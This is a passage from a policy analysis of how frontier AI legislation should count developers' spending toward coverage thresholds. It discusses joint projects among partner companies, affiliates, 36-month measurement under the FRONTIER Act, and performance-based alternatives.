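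The aggregation question also arises when several companies share the costs. Suppose A spends $500 million on AI development in a year, B $400 million and C $300 million. No company exceeds $1 billion alone, and A and B together spend only $900 million, but all three together spend $1.2 billion. The opening table shows the same pattern, measured in operations instead of dollars.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss developers that might split their spending among several corporate entities to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts can already address this, for example by "piercing the veil" between a company and its owners, or by testing whether several businesses are under common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This is a good answer for A and B, but it doesn't help with C, which is a separate business and may have joined the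 project for good reasons. The sample clause doesn't mention affiliates or partners. In their conclusion, Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to "related entities acting in concert", which would cover more cases, although C could argue that it isn't related to the other two.

Adding C to the group also matters more when the law regulates companies rather than models. A rule about one model would make C share responsibility for that model, while a rule about the company might also cover C's security, staff checks and other research because it contributed a quarter of one project. If A puts $300 million into a new joint venture that spends it on training, the law also has to specify whether the money counts as A's spending, the joint venture's or both, and how to avoid counting it twice if the two are affiliates.

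The measurement period also matters, because a company that spends $600 million a year for two years never exceeds $1 billion in a calendar year. The FRONTIER Act, which combines model and company thresholds, reduces this problem by measuring spending over 36 months. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Jay Obernolte's office, 2026) that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators. Independent partners that each stay below the spending limits would also avoid the heavier duties, though any that counts as a frontier developer would still have to publish transparency reports.

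Some proposals would define the frontier by performance. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to have a federal AI centre develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. With such a definition, there would be no need to add up the partners' operations, because the way they divided the work does not change how well the model performs. The law would still have to specify which partner runs the tests.

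Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore removes some difficult questions about where one model ends and another begins and which operations count as training. It still requires deciding whose contributions to add, but among affiliates and joint ventures rather than for a model. Their sample clause could cover cooperation by adding affiliates' spending and each partner's spending on a joint project, counting money that passes between them only once. A partner like C, which is covered only because of that project, should have duties only for its work on the project.
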